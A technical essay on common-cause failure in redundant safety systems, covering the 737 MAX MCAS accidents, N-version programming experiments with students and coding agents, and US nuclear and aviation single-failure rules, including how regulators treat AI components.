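The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

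According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second and by at most 2.5 degrees per command. A full command therefore takes just over nine seconds.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on one at a time. *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, in the trade publication Leeham News, describes one sensor as active and the other as on standby. As with Ariane 5's inertial units, a standby is useful only if something detects that the active one has failed. The aircraft's air data unit could detect a broken wire and mark the reading invalid, but it could not detect a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor, which produce what the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data.

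Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They countered with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. Using the switches reset MCAS, and it acted again five seconds after the pilots released them. This cycle repeated more than 20 times over the next six minutes or so, stopping only briefly when the pilots extended the flaps. All 189 people on board died.

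On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

### How the hazard was rated

Aircraft makers begin a safety analysis with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly, and they rate the result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload, while a catastrophic one prevents the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

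Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major". According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, FMEA and fault tree analysis were mandatory only for failures rated hazardous or catastrophic. The major rating therefore meant that neither analysis was required, and Boeing did no specific fault tree for an unwanted MCAS command. KNKT concluded that an FMEA could have identified the single sensor as a weak point.

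The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, describes them. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the column, without exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately re-trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the column. If necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure and flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance, which gave an expected response time of three seconds.

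On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. That response was faster than assumed, but pulling the column didn't stop MCAS. He used the trim switches only after the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds on the first activation and eight seconds on the second. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely, but they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem.

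Boeing first tested the hazard in a flight simulator in 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and kept the hazard's "major" rating. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether pilots tried the new limit in the simulator. One section reports they did and rated it minor, while another concludes that nobody simulated it.

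Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each command. That judgement holds only if the pilots undo the whole command every time. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot trims back 2 degrees. After five rounds, the aircraft is 2.5 degrees out of trim. Near the end of the Lion Air flight, the first officer was pulling with a force of 103 pounds, above the certification limit of 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull.

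In the simulator tests, Boeing also moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that caused the failure. In the real flights, that reading also set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall. An alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. Lion Air's aircraft didn't have the gauge, and the airline's flight manuals didn't mention MCAS.

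### Pilots as the compensating provision

In FMEA terms, Boeing counted the pilots as the compensating provision. Its hazard assessment amounts to the first row of the table, but an FMEA of the sensor should have produced the second.

| Status | Failure and cause | Detection | Compensation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | MCAS moves the stabiliser when it shouldn't, whatever the cause | Trim wheel turns, column gets heavier, nose drops | Pilots pull, re-trim or use the cutout switches | Major |
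| Missing | One angle-of-attack sensor reads too high, so MCAS activates repeatedly | No alert that identifies the sensor, unless the airline chose the gauge | The same pilots, with a stick shaker and several other alerts to deal with | Catastrophic |

The chance of an accident from this fault is

P(accident) = P(sensor reads high) × P(crew fails to recover | sensor reads high)

The simulator tests were evidence of the probability that a crew fails to recover when the stabiliser moves and everything else in the cockpit is normal. That probability should be much lower than the probability of failing to recover when a faulty sensor triggers MCAS, because the faulty reading also made the pilots' job harder. The sensor was therefore a coupling factor between MCAS and the pilots who were supposed to back it up.

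Three crews in these investigations faced the fault, and two of them crashed. Three encounters are too few to calculate a failure rate, but two crashes are hard to reconcile with crews being a reliable backup. If crews failed to recover only once in 100 encounters, two crashes would take about 200 encounters on average.

After the Lion Air accident, the FAA concluded from the crew who had landed safely that an average crew with no prior knowledge could resolve the problem using existing procedures. On 7 November 2018, it ordered airlines to adopt a revised cutout procedure as an interim measure, while MCAS stayed the same.

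The recorded data suggest that the Ethiopian Airlines crew, four months later, did use the cutout switches. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim moved again, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS activated five seconds later.

Better training or crew coordination might have saved either flight, though the NTSB stressed that its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. An audit that relies on people still needs an estimate of how often they will fail. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. It also compares the crashes with that of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew to diagnose blocked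 airspeed probes.

Boeing had also examined the angle-of-attack sensors in a separate analysis of the system that supplies airspeed and altitude. In one scenario, one sensor was lost and the other then gave a false reading. Boeing considered the resulting unreliable displays potentially catastrophic, but it treated the two failures as independent and found the combination improbable enough to meet the requirements. However, a single bad reading was enough to activate MCAS. An FMEA row listing the sensor's effects on every system that used it would have combined the findings of the two analyses.

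### The redesigned comparison

In the new software, each flight control computer receives readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS does not activate. Boeing chose the threshold to allow for sensor tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. The readings differed by about four times the threshold on the Lion Air flight and about eleven times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The software also selects a middle value from its inputs to guard against an oscillating false signal.

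This is a 2oo2 arrangement, so one sensor that gives no signal can block the function. That is acceptable here because the aircraft needs MCAS only in unusual manoeuvres, and switching it off is safe when the two sensors' readings disagree.

The comparison can still miss an error that affects both sensors equally, such as a calibration mistake that one repair shop made on both. The FAA addressed this risk separately. The sensor's repair manual now requires a final independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before returning it to service.

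Other changes limit the effect of a false reading that gets through. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. It also stops before the stabiliser reaches a position that the pilots couldn't counter with the column alone.

The FAA also required that safety no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the stabiliser controls again, they found another failure that broke this rule. A very unlikely fault could make a flight control computer send the stabiliser a wrong command, and the pilots would have had to intervene in time. Boeing added a monitor across the computers that detects and stops such commands.

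Comparing the outputs of the two inertial units would not have saved Ariane 5. Both units ran the same software on the same flight, so their outputs would have agreed until both shut down, and a rocket cannot keep flying without attitude data. The designers had provided a backup but wrongly assumed it was independent. The 737 MAX had a second sensor available that would have exposed the error, but Boeing had accepted a single sensor because it counted on the pilots to handle a failure.

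Both errors were in rules that an engineer could read. The Ariane 5 engineers had a list of seven variables to check and could have protected the horizontal bias with a few lines of code. MCAS's dependence on one sensor was written into its design. An auditor of the shuttle's neural network would have no comparable list of variables to check.

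## Programs written independently by people and by coding agents

Ariane 5's two guidance units ran identical software, so the same overflow stopped both. An obvious remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write each channel's program from the same specification and put the results to a vote. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, describe it as one of two early ways to limit the harm from bugs. The other is the recovery block, in which a program checks its own result and runs a differently written backup if the check fails.

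Suppose each of three versions of a program fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail on the same input only about three times in a million. In the 1980s some supporters argued that teams could therefore test each version less, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Airbus already ran two programs side by side in the slat and flap controls of its A310. Swedish State Railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

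### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities in it. Each program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

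The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. The students received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, so that they would not filter the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs, compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a trusted reference program, and counted any difference as a failure.

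Individually, the programs were very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The original table lists 21 failing versions, though some later summaries give 24. However, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 127, which Knight and Leveson don't print but which follows from their formula and failure counts. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

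Working at different universities did not keep the teams from making the same mistakes, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One of these faults concerned a check on whether three points lie on a straight line. Programmers can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at the end of the line and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. The programmers had gone wrong at the same difficult parts of the problem, and Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification.

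Majority voting still helped a good deal. The published counts imply that the average version failed on 702 inputs per million and the average trio, taking a majority vote, on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that failures are independent only for this one problem, and wrote that they did not know whether the result would extend to others. They said N-version programming might still work, but a reliability estimate that assumes independence could be far too optimistic.

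### The dispute over the method

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming, whereas real N-version programming follows a strict development process. They also considered 200 acceptance tests too few and the six-page specification too small.

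Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They said that the 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing, and that their specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmers. They argued that UCLA's 64-page specification for a later experiment made the versions more alike by prescribing the algorithms.

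The UCLA group also reported that identical faults were rare, with only one matching pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. This doesn't show that the programs fail independently, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson saw this happen with faults in apparently unrelated parts of their programs.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a wrong majority does harm only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no correct majority has still failed to do its job. Joseph's distinction matters for a warehouse cart, which can brake whenever two channels disagree, but it helps little in an aircraft that has to keep flying.

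The strongest support for the original result came from a NASA-led experiment in which 20 versions from four universities also did not fail independently. Its development process was close to the one the critics recommended, and another of the critics, John Kelly, took part. All these experiments used students, so it remained unsettled whether professionals would make fewer shared mistakes.

### Why teams that never communicate fail together

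*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically why separately written programs were unlikely to fail independently. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. θ(x) might be close to zero for an easy input and 0.2 for a difficult one.

Now choose two programmers at random and give their versions the same input x. The programmers worked separately, so the chance that both versions fail on that input is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs that the machine meets in use gives

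P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step uses the definition of variance. The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance is the extra risk, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. If the first version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second version is more likely to fail too, even if the teams work on different continents.

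For three versions and a majority vote, the same reasoning gives a failure probability of E[3θ² − 2θ³]. If θ is 0.1 on some input, voting reduces the chance of failure to 0.028. If θ is 0.6, voting raises it to 0.648, because most programmers make the mistake and the wrong versions tend to outvote the correct ones. Adding more versions raises the chance of failure on such an input further.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

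P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

The following example uses the straight-line check and invented numbers. Suppose the program receives two inputs equally often. Input 1 is a tiny triangle, and input 2 is three points in a line, with the angle measured at the middle one. Team A measures angles, so it rarely fails on the triangle but often forgets the 180° case. Team B could also measure angles, or it could calculate the triangle's area, which is zero when the points are in a line. The area method handles input 2 easily, but rounding can make the tiny triangle's area look like zero. In every row of the table, team A's chance of failure is 1% on input 1 and 19% on input 2.

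| Team B's method | Team B fails on input 1 | Team B fails on input 2 | Covariance | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles, like team A | 1% | 19% | +0.0081 | 1.81% |
| A method equally good at both | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.00% |
| Area | 19% | 1% | −0.0081 | 0.19% |

Team B's average failure rate is 10% in all three rows. Only the position of its failures changes, yet the chance of a joint failure varies almost tenfold. In the last row, a joint failure is less likely than it would be if the failures were independent.

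The same mathematics applies to physical parts. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* considers hardware whose chance of failure varies with its operating environment. Two sensors that are both more likely to fail in damp conditions will tend to fail together on wet days. If one is more likely to fail in damp conditions and the other in heat, they may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

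None of this gives an engineer the covariance for a particular machine. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that assessors need to estimate the actual dependence between versions and that this is hard. A team can choose methods that look complementary without knowing whether the covariance is negative.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

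N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work because writing a program several times was expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have started experimenting with it again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no program or one that crashed. The researchers then ran the 48 versions on a million random inputs.

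The table compares the two experiments. The pair figures, the 1986 trio figure and the trio figures that assume independence are calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
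| Average failures per million: one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million: both of a pair | 13 | 57 |
| Average failures per million: majority of a trio | 37 | 131 |
| Majority of a trio, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents did worse than the students in the pair and trio rows, which are more relevant to a redundant machine than the total count of joint failures. The agents look closer to independence in the total count, where their joint failures exceed the prediction by a factor of 3.7, compared with about ten for the students. But in that total, an input on which two versions fail counts the same as one on which 18 do. The comparison between agents and students is rough, because the two experiments used different reference programs and test generators.

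Most of the agents' joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require finding the smallest circle that covers three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest covering circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 8, the points fit, but the faulty code reports that they don't.

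Using a different language or supplier did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. The researchers could compare 146 pairs of versions that were written in different languages and had each failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex was the exception among the agent systems, as none of its 11 admitted programs failed on any of the million inputs.

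### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 versions and found that voting cut the average number of failures from 387 per million for a single version to 131 for a trio. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But much of the reduction comes from outvoting a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for 218 of the original 387. Without that program, the single-version average would have been about 173.

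Voting was much less effective against the circle mistake. The published averages imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. A randomly chosen version therefore had a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, and a random trio had a 31.3% chance of containing at least two of them. That comes to an average of about 131 failures per trio, which accounts for nearly all the failures that remained after voting. Eckhardt and Lee's formula, 3θ² − 2θ³, gives nearly the same probability for a trio, 31.6% when θ is 0.375.

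In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) report a second experiment with many more problems, using 224 from programming contests. They tested 12 models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then measured how often the remaining programs passed every test for a problem. The average pass rate was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five.

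The researchers compared these gains with what voting would have achieved if each program's failures had been spread randomly across the tests. Votes of three achieved 43% of that gain, and votes of five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure fell to 27%. This baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from difficult tests rather than anything specific to language models. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect, which still reduces the benefit of adding redundant programs.

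The researchers also read through about 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In a problem about which values on a grid were connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were laid out.

The strongest pair of models scored 0.97 together, but the better of the two, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 alone. The large reduction that Ron and colleagues report for trios is relative to the average version. No trio did better than their best single versions, 27 of which never failed. In both experiments, voting beat a program picked at random but did not beat the best one.

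One argument for voting is that a developer may not know which program is best. A program that fails on 419 inputs per million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Finding the fault with 95% confidence would take about 7,000 tests and a reference program that gives the right answers. Comparing the versions with each other is easier because it needs no reference program. On those 419 inputs, 18 versions gave a wrong answer and the other 30 did not, so the disagreement would have led a developer to the mistake before the code went into a machine. Agreement proves much less than disagreement, since all the versions may be wrong.

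### Generated code in redundant controllers

If a manufacturer uses coding agents to write the programs for two redundant brake controllers, an analyst would need to estimate the programs' beta factor. It was about 1.8% for a random pair of student programs in the 1986 experiment and about 15% for a random pair of agent programs, which is three times the highest value that the IEC 61508 checklist gives for computing hardware. Individual pairs ranged from no shared failures to complete overlap, so even a measured average could be far from the beta factor of the two programs the manufacturer installs.

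Whether this is good enough depends on the target. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, according to Littlewood and colleagues. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands could meet that requirement with a beta factor of 10%, assuming that either one can trigger the shutdown. The target for flight controls is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. If two versions each failed at 10⁻⁶ per hour, a beta factor of 1.8% would leave 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ joint failures per hour, which is 18 times the target.

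Using different models is the best-supported way to reduce the overlap in failures. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing models raised the realised gain for votes of three from 27% to 44%, while mixing languages raised it from 37% to 44%. Mixing prompts barely helped, even though one of the three styles asked for unconventional solutions. Even the least similar pair of models failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so the experiment gave no sign of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible.

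Neither experiment assigned the agents different methods, such as using angles in one controller and areas in the other. Doing so would be closer to what Littlewood and Miller had in mind and is worth testing. Both experiments also used self-contained problems with precise specifications, whereas a brake controller runs for hours and its behaviour depends on earlier inputs. Nogueira and colleagues expect real systems to show more correlation.

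A manufacturer that also uses a model to review the generated code has a similar problem. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to a model that writes code and another that checks it. If both do poorly on the same cases, the checker will tend to miss the flaws that the writer produces. Hiring a separate company to review the code doesn't solve this if that company licenses the same model.

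Ghanem has not yet measured this effect but proposes a way to do so. An auditor plants known flaws in some code and compares the share of them that the checker misses with the share of the writer's own flaws that it misses. If the checker misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the writer's, the writer's flaws get past review three times as often as a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

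## The single-failure rules for reactors and aircraft

Nuclear reactors and large aircraft are legally required to tolerate single failures. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the reactors and the FAA certifies the aircraft. Both agencies have had to decide whether two channels that fail for the same reason count as one failure or two, and what a manufacturer must do about undiscovered software mistakes.

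### One failure or two

Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, which contains the design criteria for US nuclear power plants, defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety functions. In CustomsMobile's reprint, the definition continues: "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure." If a burst pipe floods a room and stops both pumps in it, the designer has to count that as one failure.

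Read literally, that sentence covers every common-cause failure, including a programming mistake that stops two identical controllers. But analysts can apply this counting rule only after they have identified the occurrence that causes the failures. Foreseeing which input will expose an unknown programming mistake is much harder than tracing a flood on a floor plan.

The NRC's safety advisers saw this gap early. NRC's *Item C-13* records their concern about identical components in nearly identical conditions, which they later extended to other multiple failures that the single-failure criterion could not predict. Examples included a sensor shared by the control and protection systems, and several simultaneous failures from a single fault, though the definition would seem to cover the latter already. Dorman (2022) notes in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that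 the introduction to Appendix A also requires applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". One of the design criteria requires diversity in how components work, but only "to the extent practical".

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on certifying aircraft systems, defines a single failure as any failure, or set of failures, "that cannot be shown to be independent". Two failures therefore count as one until the manufacturer shows that they are independent. Bombardier objected that most single failures affect only one component and proposed a definition limited to that case. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that introduced the current rule, the FAA rejected this proposal because it wanted manufacturers to treat a common failure of several parts as a single failure.

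The guidance also defines redundancy as more than one *independent* means of doing a job. By that definition, the shuttle bus whose two controllers run the same network has redundant motors but no redundancy in deciding where to steer. The guidance isn't legally binding, and a manufacturer can propose another way to show compliance.

### Digital protection systems in reactors

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. Plants have several redundant sets of this equipment. Dorman, who was the NRC's executive director for operations, explains that common-cause failure worried engineers less when the equipment was analog, because it contained no software and combined fewer functions. The NRC began receiving applications for digital protection systems in the 1970s.

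A common-cause failure can lead to a loss of function, where the system doesn't act when it should, or a false action, where it acts when it shouldn't. Under NRC guidance, the analyst assumes that a loss of function occurs during an accident or normal operation, and treats a false action as the initiating event. The shuttle's wrong steering angle would be a false action.

In July 1993 the commissioners adopted a policy with four points:

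1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough diversity and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, to cope with common-cause failures of the digital system.
2. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant works out what would happen if a common-cause failure disabled the digital system too. The applicant can use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones.
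3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing that function or a different one, and show that the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
4. The main control room must have independent and diverse displays and controls, so that operators can start the critical safety functions by hand.

The analyst assumes that the shared failure has happened and examines what still works, so this assessment does not require an estimate of the beta factor. On Ariane 5, no source of inertial data remained after both inertial units stopped.

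### How an applicant can avoid a diverse backup

Dorman considered the 1993 policy successful but too rigid, because its third point required a diverse backup even when the failure added very little to the plant's risk. He asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations. They approved an edited version of his proposal on 25 May 2023, and Veil passed the decision on to the NRC's reactor staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

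The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires an applicant to show, for each common-cause failure, that the design reasonably prevents it, that something else in the plant mitigates it, or that it isn't significant to the plant's risk. If the failure is significant and the applicant's other measures are inadequate, the applicant must still provide a diverse backup.

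Dorman expected applicants to show that a failure isn't significant by using a bounding calculation, which replaces an unknown probability with a deliberately pessimistic one. Suppose a leak that needs emergency cooling occurs once in 1,000 years, and operators who start the cooling by hand fail once in 100 attempts. If the applicant assumes that the digital system always fails, the risk of core damage from this leak is 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or one in 100,000 per year. If that is low enough, the applicant doesn't have to estimate how reliable the software is. Otherwise, the applicant has to justify a less pessimistic probability or provide a backup.

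The staff restricted the prevention route for the most important systems. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to put a trustworthy probability on digital common-cause failures, so the staff would not approve a numerical argument that good design had made such a failure less likely for these systems. The plant risk models of the time also couldn't compare one design technique with another. An applicant who scored a low β on a checklist would probably not have persuaded the staff with it. For systems of low importance, the staff accepted a qualitative argument that failure was sufficiently unlikely.

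The industry objects that compulsory diversity adds cost and complexity. A backup is another system to design, test and maintain, and it can act at the wrong moment. Campbell (2022) sent the NRC a white paper on the policy, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The policy partly meets the objection by letting applicants match the effort they put into the assessment to the risk. It also allows the backup to be ordinary equipment of sufficient quality or an operator with enough time to act.

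The institute also wanted risk calculations to apply to the manual controls in the fourth point. Dorman's staff thought this impractical, because without separate controls the operators couldn't step in after the digital system failed. The commissioners' version nonetheless lets an applicant propose a different approach to the fourth point if the plant is equally safe.

### No catastrophic single failure, however unlikely

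Section 25.1309 of Title 14, the general rule for systems on large aircraft, sets limits based on how severe the effects of a failure would be. The current text took effect on 26 September 2024.

| Severity | Required likelihood | Usual limit per flight hour | Can a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| Catastrophic (multiple deaths) | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | No |

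The numbers come from FAA guidance, while the rule itself defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. The two are roughly consistent, since a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected to occur 0.06 times across 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours.

A catastrophic condition has to pass both tests in its row. If losing one valve would bring down the aircraft, the design does not comply, even if the aircraft's maker calculates that the valve fails once in 10¹² hours, which is a thousand times better than the numerical limit. Under FAA guidance, designers should assume that any single element fails during any one flight, "regardless of its probability". One good reason is that nobody can check such figures. Demonstrating even a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence would take three billion flight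 hours without a failure.

The ban has exceptions for failures that other rules cover, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing. It also applies only to conditions that someone has classified as catastrophic, and the 737 MAX assessment got that classification wrong. At Congress's instruction, the 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

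### Failures that nobody has noticed

Before the 2024 revision, the FAA could certify an aircraft that a single latent (hidden) failure would leave one further failure away from a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such latent failures where practical, and otherwise keep the time they can stay hidden as short as possible. Manufacturers are exempt from both requirements if the aircraft meets the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions with the latent failure already present.

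When two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show three more things:

- Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
- With any one latent failure present, the remaining probability of the catastrophe is remote, or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

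In the shuttle's steering, the standby motor fails unnoticed at 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and channel A fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the design just meets the second condition. The third condition allows at most a 1 in 1,000 probability that the standby motor has already failed. That probability is reached after 333 hours, so testing the motor every 4,000 hours would be far too infrequent.

Even testing the standby motor every 333 hours isn't enough. The average probability that it has failed would be 0.0005, so the shuttle would lose both motors at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Meeting the limit would require a test about every 67 hours. On an aircraft, the manufacturer would have to include any such test in the maintenance instructions as a mandatory task.

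The FAA first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where four or five failures had to coincide, and that it could force companies to redesign conventional systems. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance as one way to comply.

Garmin also questioned whether the benefit justified the cost for systems that had never had to meet such limits. The FAA replied that manufacturers already had to meet nearly identical European requirements, so the American rule would add little or no cost. That is a fair description of the American rule's effect, but it doesn't settle whether the requirement was worth its cost when Europe introduced it in 2020.

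### Neural networks under these rules

The aircraft definitions are awkward to apply to a neural network. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, and it classes a mistake in design as an error. The shuttle's network has not changed since the engineers installed it, so its wrong angle at roadworks looks more like an error. A catastrophic condition must still be extremely improbable, even if an error causes it.

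The FAA and manufacturers address errors in complex systems through development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. This suits written software better than a neural network, because nobody can find a network's mistakes by reading it. If an assessor did count the wrong angle as a failure, two controllers with the same network would have a catastrophic single failure. Two controllers with different networks would too, until the manufacturer showed that the networks fail independently. This is an inference from general definitions that the FAA did not write specifically for machine learning.

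The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in 2024. It is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. The regulators state that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of its safety. They conclude that confidence may have to come from the design of the system around the component.

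The regulators expect redundancy, diversity and separation to remain useful for AI systems, and they accept that AI-based techniques might help manage the remaining risk. The protection they describe in most detail is a simpler or more robust system that limits what the AI can do or takes over when it fails. Their hardest category is AI whose failure could seriously affect safety and whose output people have no time to check, such as an AI-optimised protection algorithm. In these cases, either the AI must work or something more robust must compensate if it fails. For some uses, they think the consequences may be too serious to justify AI at all.

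The rules don't rule out a second network as a backup, but getting one accepted would be hard. Under the NRC's 2023 policy, the applicant would need a documented reason to believe that the two networks were unlikely to fail together. Using networks from different suppliers would be weak evidence of that, given how often coding agents from different suppliers failed on the same inputs.

The NRC's policy accepts a human operator as the diverse means of backup, but the three regulators warn that people may stop monitoring an AI system that usually works well. They also point out that the same AI system could cause a common failure at several reactor sites, which an audit of one plant could easily miss.

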